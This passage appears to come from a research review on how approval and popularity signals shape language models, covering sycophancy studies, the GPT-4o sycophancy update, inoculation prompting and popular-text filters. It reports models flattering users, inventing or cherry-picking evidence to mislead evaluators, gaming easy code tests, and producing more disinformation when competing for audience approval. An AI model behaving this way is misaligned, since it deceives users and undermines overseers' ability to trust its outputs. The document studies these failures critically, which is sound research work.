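If no episode in the data reached a certain return, even an ideal model has no correct response to a request for it, because the formula for the model's behaviour divides by the probability of that return, which is zero. In the gamble, the response to a request for 20 or for 7 is therefore undefined. A trained network will still produce an answer, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the training objective does not constrain that answer.

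*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that users of Decision Transformer generally set the first request above the highest theoretically possible return, and that it performs worse when requests are too high or too low. One reason may be that the reward earned at each step is subtracted from the requested return. If someone asks for 100 on a task where 60 is the maximum, the model approaches the end with at least 40 still to earn, a situation that never occurred in training.

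Asking for a higher score than any in the training data sometimes works. In Seaquest, Chen and colleagues obtained higher scores by asking for more than the best episode in the dataset. *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a four-legged robot that earned higher rewards when a return was requested than when none was, even if the requested return was outside the training range. These results show that a network can learn a trend, such as moving faster for higher returns, and continue it a little beyond the training data, but they don't show that the trend will continue on another task.

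Schmidhuber suggested asking for as much as twice the best reward so far, but in a system that keeps learning. If an attempt fails, it is added to the training data and labelled with the return it actually achieved. A model trained once on a fixed dataset gets no such correction. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) shows that repeating this process doesn't guarantee success on tasks that involve chance.

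### Good and bad labels in text

Korbak and colleagues tested score labels in language model pretraining. They compared five training objectives on three tasks: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and following a style guide for Python code. For the conditional objective, they marked sentences or lines of code as "good" or "bad" depending on whether a reward model's score for them reached a threshold.

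*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the same experiments in more detail. In the tests on avoiding offensive text and personal information, the researchers prevented the model from writing either the "good" or the "bad" marker. In the code style test, they blocked only the "bad" marker, so the model could write "good" before each new line.

Conditional training gave the best compromise between satisfying the preferences and preserving the model's abilities. Models trained this way did as well on other language tasks as ordinarily pretrained models, before and after further training on those tasks. Using the feedback throughout pretraining also satisfied the preferences much better than pretraining normally and then correcting the model with feedback, which Korbak and colleagues describe as learning undesirable behaviour and then unlearning it.

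The model lost some ability, which showed when the researchers compared its predictions with text written by GPT-3. It had trained on text full of markers, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* suggests that the loss occurred because ordinary text without them was unfamiliar.

A developer who prompts a model with a "good" marker is requesting only typical text from above the threshold, because the model can't tell from the marker whether a sentence barely passed or was excellent. Raising the threshold sets a higher standard but leaves fewer good examples to learn from. With more levels, a developer can make finer requests. CICERO's skill ratings had five levels, and asking for 5 stayed within the range of the data. Labels for the source of a text would work in the same way. If each forum post carried its author's name, a user could ask for posts like Ana's, even if the developer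 hadn't decided in advance that Ana was worth copying.

### What the labels do to a model's values

Labelling keeps the disliked examples that a filter would remove, so the model learns to produce both liked and disliked text. This can be an advantage. Schmidhuber noted that a system which discards its less rewarding trials may lose the ability to follow commands for low reward, and a language model trained without any insults may be worse at recognising one. But anyone who can supply the "bad" label can still make the model produce the disliked behaviour.

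Labels also separate only the traits they describe. In the earlier forum example, a label for votes alone didn't separate the 30 hostile posts from the other 80 that passed the threshold. If every post also had an accurate label for hostility, someone could ask for a highly voted post that wasn't hostile, and an ideal model would imitate only those 80. If the labelling missed ten of the 30 hostile posts, the model would imitate 90 posts and still be hostile 11.1% of the time.

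Inoculation prompting tests whether labelling an unwanted trait during training can keep it from appearing when the label is absent. A developer takes every training example that shows the trait and adds an instruction asking for it, then leaves the instruction out when using the model. Fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can make it behave maliciously on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on such code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" rarely behaved maliciously when they had no system prompt (a general instruction given before a conversation). They also behaved well when told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

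The models had still learned the behaviour. Telling them "You are evil" brought it back fairly easily, as one would expect from a label. More surprisingly, instructions about writing code also brought it back. Even "You write secure code" produced some malicious behaviour, presumably because the training examples had been about code. The models had associated the behaviour with other features of those examples as well as with the intended label.

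*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts tended to bring back a suppressed behaviour when they put the model into an internal state close to the one produced by the inoculated training examples. Similarity between internal states predicted this better than similarity in wording or meaning, so a developer can't find all the risky prompts by looking for paraphrases of the original instruction. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in two sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5.

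Inoculation also seems to depend on how the model already responds to the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites Wichers and colleagues' finding that prompts that draw out the trait more strongly before training tend to suppress it better afterwards. This makes sense because, if the instruction already makes the unwanted text probable, that text adds little to the loss, so training does less to change the model's default behaviour. But in several experiments in *Inoculation Adapters*, the instructions often failed to draw out the trait, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. The researchers had to try ten rewordings to find a better one, which told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

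Korbak and colleagues' markers had no meaning before training, so the model had to learn what they stood for from the labelled text. Both markers appeared throughout pretraining, often in the same document, which gave the model good and bad sentences on the same subject. The code used for inoculation lacked this contrast, because every example had the trait and the same instruction. Contrasting labels might attach a trait more precisely to its marker, but the inoculation results don't test this. A developer would have to check whether prompts without the "bad" marker can still produce the behaviour it labels.

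## What happens when people's approval selects the examples?

Votes and game results usually apply to things people have already made. A developer can also have a model write several answers to each prompt, ask people to pick the one they like best, and fine-tune the same model on the chosen answers. In this setup, the model is its own demonstrator, and human approval is the esteem signal.

### From choices to training

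The simplest version, rejection fine-tuning, is best-of-n selection followed by behavioural cloning of the winning answers. People can't compare answers to millions of prompts, so a reward model usually stands in for them. The standard kind gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Two answers with equal scores are each chosen half the time, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other is chosen 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the recorded choices as well as possible.

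Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores repeatedly. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring answers more probable, so the next batch comes from a model that has already changed. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. If people preferred A to B, the loss for that pair is

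−log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started as. Training lowers the loss by making A more probable relative to B than it was at the start, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

With any of these methods, traits that tend to win people's approval should become more common, as in the covariance formula. A developer can't work out from the formula which traits those are.

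### Votes as preferences

Forums already contain millions of judgements of this kind. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, several people often answer the same question and readers vote on their answers. A developer can pair two answers and treat the one with more votes as preferred. As with the ELI5 answers, comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of the question's popularity, but earlier answers have still had longer to collect votes. One remedy is to keep only pairs in which the later answer has more votes.

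Even when people vote sensibly, a reward model trained on their votes can favour the wrong features. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a language model against a reward model learned from Stack Exchange upvotes. The language model wrote long answers of lower quality. Long forum answers may earn votes because people put effort into them, but a language model can produce long answers without that effort.

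Forum answers seem less prone to flattery than other training data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured how far training texts lay along a direction in a model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing. Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes, scored lower for agreement than both the instruction data and the preference data of all three model families they studied. This may be because most forum voters are bystanders who gain nothing when an answer flatters the person who asked. But the score measures the tone of the texts, not which of two answers the voters favoured.

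Public leaderboards use votes to rank whole models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and choose the better one. The ranking can use the same formula as a reward model, with one score per model instead of one per answer. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one model's answers are longer and win 60% of the votes for that reason. Its score would be higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which is about 70 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

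This is a realistic worry, because Wen and colleagues cite evidence that people approve flawed answers that are assertive or verbose. A leaderboard can correct for such effects by adding terms for differences in length and formatting to the formula. But the correction may go too far, because some answers are longer only because they contain more of what the reader needed.

### Does approval reward agreement?

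Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave an argument more positive feedback if the user said they liked it. Their accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When the user replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

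All five assistants had trained on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in human preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices when the others stayed the same.

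No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness helped, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that helped most, although its exact rank depended on the details of the analysis.

An effect of this size can still grow over repeated rounds of training. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a flattering answer beats an equally good plain one 56% of the time. If the developer repeatedly samples pairs of answers, keeps the winner of each pair and retrains the model on the winners, a model that imitated them perfectly would flatter 53% of the time after one round and 77% after ten.

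Actual training had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgements, to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Selecting from more answers made the chosen answer less likely to adopt a user's wrong beliefs or repeat a user's mistakes. However, Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and during that stage it became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to their tastes.

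They also tested Claude 2's reward model on 266 common misconceptions. For each, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and used another reward model to pick the most persuasive one. Claude 2's reward model scored this sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred explained corrections to sycophantic answers, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

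Agreement isn't always a fault, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model assess whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. Its judgements matched human graders' about 92% of the time. The first three columns of figures below show how the preferred answer compared with the alternative. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the last column gives the share of preferred answers that were more agreeable minus the share that were less agreeable.

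| Dataset | Who judged | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors with their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

In the first two datasets, when the answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. Much of this preference is harmless, because it also appears when the user is right. More worryingly, the last column shows that Chatbot Arena's visitors clearly favoured agreement with bad moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. People may be more willing to approve of agreement when the claim is their own, but the datasets also differ in their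 prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison can't show whether this is the reason.

Yang and colleagues question whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three families of small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of training. Their three tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, or validated a user's behaviour and assumptions. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Every model's score before preference training was already at least 92% of its score afterwards.

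Much of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. On the test of validating users, this stage raised Tülu 3's score from 47.5% to 74.5%, and the score was 73.7% after preference training. On the opinion test, all three models agreed with the user more than 70% of the time before any fine-tuning.

These results don't rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred answers lay further along the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, so the preference data did favour the trait. Larger assistants that had already been through preference training also wrote many of the example conversations, so the small models could have picked up the effects of people's approval by imitating them.

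Many newer assistants also receive information about the user along with the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement that the facts didn't support. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The profile has this effect while the model is in use, so better preference data might not prevent it.

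### Convincing without being correct

A person who can't check an answer has to judge it by how convincing it seems. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches models to take advantage of this. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, then asked people to judge 250 outputs from each model before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for each story question or ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

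After the model was trained against a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, people approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers about the stories, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Evaluators accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. They reported that the model invented or cherry-picked supporting evidence.

In the programming task, approval also rose, by 14.3 points, with little change in correctness. That training did not use human preferences directly. The evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

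Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the story experiment had serious flaws. The training code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500, so the model usually didn't have the information it needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story and could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, and switched to a newer language model that could handle it, accuracy rose along with the reward.

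Wen and colleagues reply that many developers truncate text, and that real evaluators don't have time to read everything either. That is a reason to treat the experiment as a model of badly informed supervision, but not as evidence about RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, so the size of the effect in a well-built system is still unknown.

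### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. According to OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

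A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 0.7 and a flattering reply 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts half as much as the main one, the correction wins by 1.0 to 0.95. If the two count equally, flattery wins by 1.4 to 1.3, even though the main signal still scores the correction higher.

OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and did not report testing the same update without the thumbs signal. User feedback probably contributed, but we can't tell how much.

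The testing failed partly because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and their patterns of use, and the users seemed to like it. But if a model has learned to win approval, further approval can't show whether its answers are good. The model also did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well.

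Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and let problems with personality, deception or reliability block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to let users opt into early testing and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. The change to feedback addresses the reward itself, but a user can also be satisfied for months with an assistant that always agrees.

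### Simulated customers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for an audience's approval makes models less honest. Two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. For each of 1,024 sources, a model wrote two versions and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them.

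One training method was rejection fine-tuning on the version that the majority chose, along with the reasoning that the model had written before it. The other, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member said about the two versions. For each source, its loss is

−log p(preferred version | source) − λ Σ log p(comment i | source, both versions)

where the sum runs over the 20 audience members and λ is 1. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the untrained ones on 1,024 new sources.

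They summarise the results as 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The two figures in each pair are on different scales. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3% more sales" means the trained model's pitch beat the untrained model's in 56.3% of contests. The increases in misconduct are percentages of the original rates, which were mostly low.

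The pairs for sales and elections also combine results from different training runs. For sales, the 6.3% comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% comes from Llama with text feedback and the 22.3% from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. The table instead pairs each gain with the misconduct of the same trained model.

| Task | Model and method | Contests won | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
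|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

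The rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran their detector three times on each set of pitches. It flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained Llama's pitches, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of those from the model trained with text feedback, so the whole increase comes from one run. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much firmer. The count rose from about 17 posts before training to 49 after, with little variation between runs. But on the same task, Llama's posts became more accurate and won more contests.

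GPT-4o acted as the detector by answering a fixed question about each text. For disinformation, the question was whether the text contained a number or quantitative claim missing from the source. This catches a post that raises a death toll from 78 to 80, but not a false story without figures. It would also flag a correct figure that the model knew from elsewhere.

El and Zou checked the detector against human judgement on 20 texts for each type of misconduct. It agreed well on most types but missed four of the ten texts that people considered unsafe encouragement. The samples were too small to detect a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a rate that low would account for every flag on the untrained Qwen's sales pitches.

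The design also leaves the role of approval unclear. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing, whichever version the audience chose. If 1.66% of Qwen's posts contain an invented figure, at most 3.3% of pairs contain one, so an audience that always chose the invented figure could raise the rate only to 3.3%. With text feedback the rate reached 4.79%, so selection can't explain the whole rise unless Qwen invented more figures for the training articles than for the test articles. Training a model on randomly chosen versions would help to separate the causes.

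The simulated people were another chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, playing characters from short biographies. The paper's two examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests. Populist language and misleading sales pitches increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. So even among simulated people, what a model learns from approval depends on who gives it.

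El and Zou had 38 people choose between sales pitches from the untrained Llama model and pitches from the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. El and Zou treated the choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them, so their statistics overstate how certain the result is. The simulated audience roughly predicted how often people would prefer the trained model, but the test doesn't show that people liked the misleading pitches, which were rare. El and Zou also note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims.

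### What better judgements can fix

People's approval also passes on traits that developers want. In the data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, people were more likely to prefer truthful answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people often favoured agreement with valid claims, and an assistant that agrees with a user who is right is both accurate and courteous. OpenAI found thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Developers would lose this information if they discarded people's judgements, so it makes more sense to improve the judgements or combine them with other evidence.

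Better-informed raters should help with questions that have a known answer. The crowdworkers who judged answers to misconceptions couldn't use the internet, and they did worst on the hardest misconceptions, where expert knowledge would matter most. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's judgements or assisting raters. Neither would help much if raters share a preference for flattery.

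Written principles can change what a reward model favours without new ratings. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored, it selected less sycophantic answers than it did without the request. But the wording of a principle matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They then trained a small model against scoring guides that either emphasised or suppressed those values. Emphasising them led to 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. With randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions.

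Checking answers directly for accuracy can reduce sycophancy more than relying on a reward model. In another experiment on misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues took a model instructed to be sycophantic and chose the best of 4,096 answers. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers chosen by Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic. A perfect judge of truthfulness would have reduced this to about 25%. In those remaining cases, none of the answers corrected the user.

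Checking answers for correctness works only where someone can establish the right answer. OLMo 3's last stage of training rewarded answers that could be verified as correct, and Yang and colleagues found that the model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during that stage. Answers to questions about politics or philosophy can't be checked this way, so rewarding correct answers on other subjects won't necessarily make a model agree with users less about them.

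## Which values and whose views does popular text pass on?

A model's opinions on immigration or marriage depend partly on whose writing it learned from, and developers cannot check them against a correct answer as they can its arithmetic. Selecting text by popularity favours the authors, subjects and attitudes that tend to attract votes, as the covariance formula shows.

### Whose writing gets through

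Reddit's voters are unrepresentative of the public. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from 2016 showing that 71% of users were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, 43% were liberal and 19% were conservative. The links they upvote also come from relatively few websites. In OpenWebText, an open copy of WebText, 1% of the 311,000 domains supply 75% of the documents. The largest sources are mostly British and American news outlets, such as the BBC and the *Guardian*.

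Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier to find out whose writing passes a filter built on such text, using equal amounts of Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books as reference texts. They then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers and used each school's location to match them to census and election data. Average scores were higher in areas with more college graduates (a correlation of 0.30) and more expensive homes (0.27). They were lower in rural areas (−0.30) and areas that voted more Republican in 2016 (−0.33).

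In a regression on 968 of the schools, school size, local wealth, education and an urban location were each still associated with higher scores when the other factors were held constant. The individual effects were small; doubling local home values, for example, was associated with a rise of one percentage point. The whole regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Small differences in score matter more when the filter is strict. Suppose one school is in a fully urban area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $500,000. Another is in an area that is 80% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $125,000. If the schools are otherwise similar, the regression predicts a score gap of about 10 points. Under the strictest filter Gao tested, an article scoring 0.35 is 60% more likely to pass than one scoring 0.25.

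Part of the gap may come from what students write about. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The comparison between schools didn't adjust for subject, so newspapers in wealthy cities may score higher because they cover more national politics. If subject explained the whole gap, the case would resemble the forum's political posts, and the main effect would be that the model learned less about the subjects rural students choose.

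Wealthier schools may also produce better journalism, but the classifier is a poor judge of that. Gururangan and colleagues compared its scores with three other standards:

- About 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones had no significant difference in scores.
- For 12,100 essays from a test of English as a foreign language, the correlation with the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more, and essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group.
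- Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than a collection of self-published novels.

This audit can't isolate the effect of popularity because only a third of the classifier's reference texts came from Reddit links. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined ten filters separately, including a classifier trained to recognise only Reddit-linked pages. They collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, extracted the creators' interests, occupations and locations, and ran each filter on another page from the same site. Some of the quality classifiers in effect filtered by subject, so they removed pages by people in different occupations at different rates.

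Filters can remove more of some groups' pages than others' without using popularity. One set of rules in the audit uses only features such as length, repetition and symbols. It removed 42% of pages from jewellery designers' sites but 16% from counsellors' sites, probably because designers rely more on pictures and product lists. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Lucy and colleagues also found that language filters can discard English pages from countries where English isn't the main language, because the filters treat each page as if it used only one language. An audit would therefore have to compare a popularity filter with other filters, as well as with the raw web, to measure what popularity adds.

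### What people react to

Popular posts also differ from unpopular ones in attitude. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to react, such as by replying, retweeting or lingering. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about them.

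The tweets the algorithm chose were more emotional and more hostile to the other political side, and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Yet participants did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets participants said they wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility, but may have contained more posts that agreed with the reader's own views.

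This study concerns a ranking based on many kinds of reaction, whereas a developer who filters text may count only likes or upvotes. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that the kind of reaction matters. They recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. A language model labelled each post in the users' feeds with the values it expressed, from a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and protecting nature.

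The table shows how well the values in different sets of posts matched the values that participants said they held. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order of priorities, 0 no relationship, and −1 the reverse order.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted by the participant | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked by the participant | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to by the participant | −0.07 | 0.06 |
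| Promoted by the ranking algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People tended to like and repost what they agreed with, but their replies were a much poorer guide to their values, perhaps because people often reply to argue. These results come from only 961 reactions by 149 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

X's algorithm promoted posts about tradition, conformity and security, and demoted posts about caring for others. Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies help explain the mismatch, since X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats reply to posts they oppose, the algorithm may show them more such posts, which attract more replies. The team has not tested this explanation experimentally.

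A developer who collects posts usually sees only the public totals of reactions from everyone on the platform. In the same study, these totals matched participants' values less well than their own likes and reposts did, and matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. On Reddit, where liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one, the totals could instead match liberals' values better. Two developers who used the same vote threshold on different sites might therefore give their models different political leanings.

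Ranking algorithms also affect like counts. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter's ranking reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88%. The study counted likes weeks after each tweet appeared, so some tweets may have had none because the algorithm had shown them to few people. A filter that selects training text by like counts therefore partly copies the platform's ranking, including any preference for divisive posts.

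### Training on popular tweets

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested what models learn from popular posts. They started with a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023 and defined popularity as the total number of likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The popular set contained tweets of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 of these reactions, and the control set contained tweets of more than 100 tokens with none. Each set had 1.22 million tokens.

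The team trained four existing chat models on each set for three passes, then on 5,000 example instructions and answers to restore their ability to follow instructions. They also gave the original models the same instruction training for comparison. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, which changed most, along with a later test on randomly chosen tweets.

| Test of Llama 3 8B | No tweets | Long, ignored tweets | Random tweets | Short, popular tweets |
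|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (higher is worse) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 83.1 | 88.8 |

Training on popular tweets led to the worst result on every test, but random tweets also did considerable damage. Most developers would be choosing between popular tweets and a general sample, not a collection of long posts that nobody liked. Scores on the science questions were 9.6 points lower with short, popular tweets than with the general sample, and 14.9 points lower than with the long, unpopular posts.

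Some of the lost reasoning ability may be a habit of answering briefly. In about three quarters of its errors on the science questions, the model trained on popular tweets answered without any reasoning. It skipped steps about as rarely as the original model when a stronger model repeatedly pointed out the faults in its answers, but criticizing its own answers didn't help.

Xing and colleagues then separated popularity from length. They trained one pair of models on popular or ignored tweets of any length, and another pair on short or long tweets of any popularity.

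| Test of Llama 3 8B | Ignored | Popular | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with step-by-step reasoning | 70.7 | 54.1 | 75.2 | 65.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 83.9 | 70.2 | 90.1 | 73.2 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (higher is worse) | 64.8 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 89.8 |

Selecting for popularity lowered the science score by 16.6 points, more than selecting for brevity did. For harmful requests, brevity had the larger effect, raising the compliance score by 28.6 points, while popularity raised it by 6.4. Most of the increase in harmful behaviour therefore seems to come from short texts, although popular tweets may also have differed from ignored ones in subject, author and tone.

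### Did popular tweets change the model's character?

The study's most striking result comes from TRAIT, a personality test for language models. Each question describes a situation and offers four responses, two that show more of the trait being tested and two that show less. The table gives the scores for psychopathy.

| Model | No tweets | Long, ignored tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
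| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Llama's score rose by 73.5 points after training on popular tweets, but it also rose by 37.5 after training on tweets that nobody had liked, so popularity can't explain about half of the rise. Further training often weakens the behaviour that developers have trained into a chat model, even when the new text is harmless, and this may be why the unliked tweets raised the score. Only the remaining 36 points could be due to differences between the two sets of tweets, which varied in length as well as popularity. The team didn't report personality scores for the models used to separate these two factors.

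A model that answered at random would choose a high-trait response half the time, so some of the rise from 2.2 to 39.7 could reflect a damaged model answering less consistently rather than a new preference for callous behaviour. Random answers can't explain a score of 75.7, which is well above 50.

The score also didn't rise steadily with the share of popular tweets. When Llama trained on mixtures of the two sets, it scored 39.3 with 20% popular tweets, 29.4 with 50% and 74.1 with 80%. The score at 50% was 10 points below the score for ignored tweets alone, though differences of that size may be partly noise.

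In the other three models, the score was also higher after training on popular tweets than on ignored ones, but by only 0.8 to 7.8 points. Qwen3's score after training on popular tweets was far below its original score. The difference went the same way in all four models, which is weak evidence of a general effect, but only one model showed a large jump.

It is also unclear what a psychopathy score means for a language model. Xing and colleagues defend the test because it requires decisions in concrete situations instead of self-descriptions, and its trait questions cover many varied scenarios. Still, choosing a cold response from a list doesn't show how a model would treat a user over a long conversation. The test also doesn't cover political opinions, religious views or loyalty to particular groups, which a popularity filter could change too.

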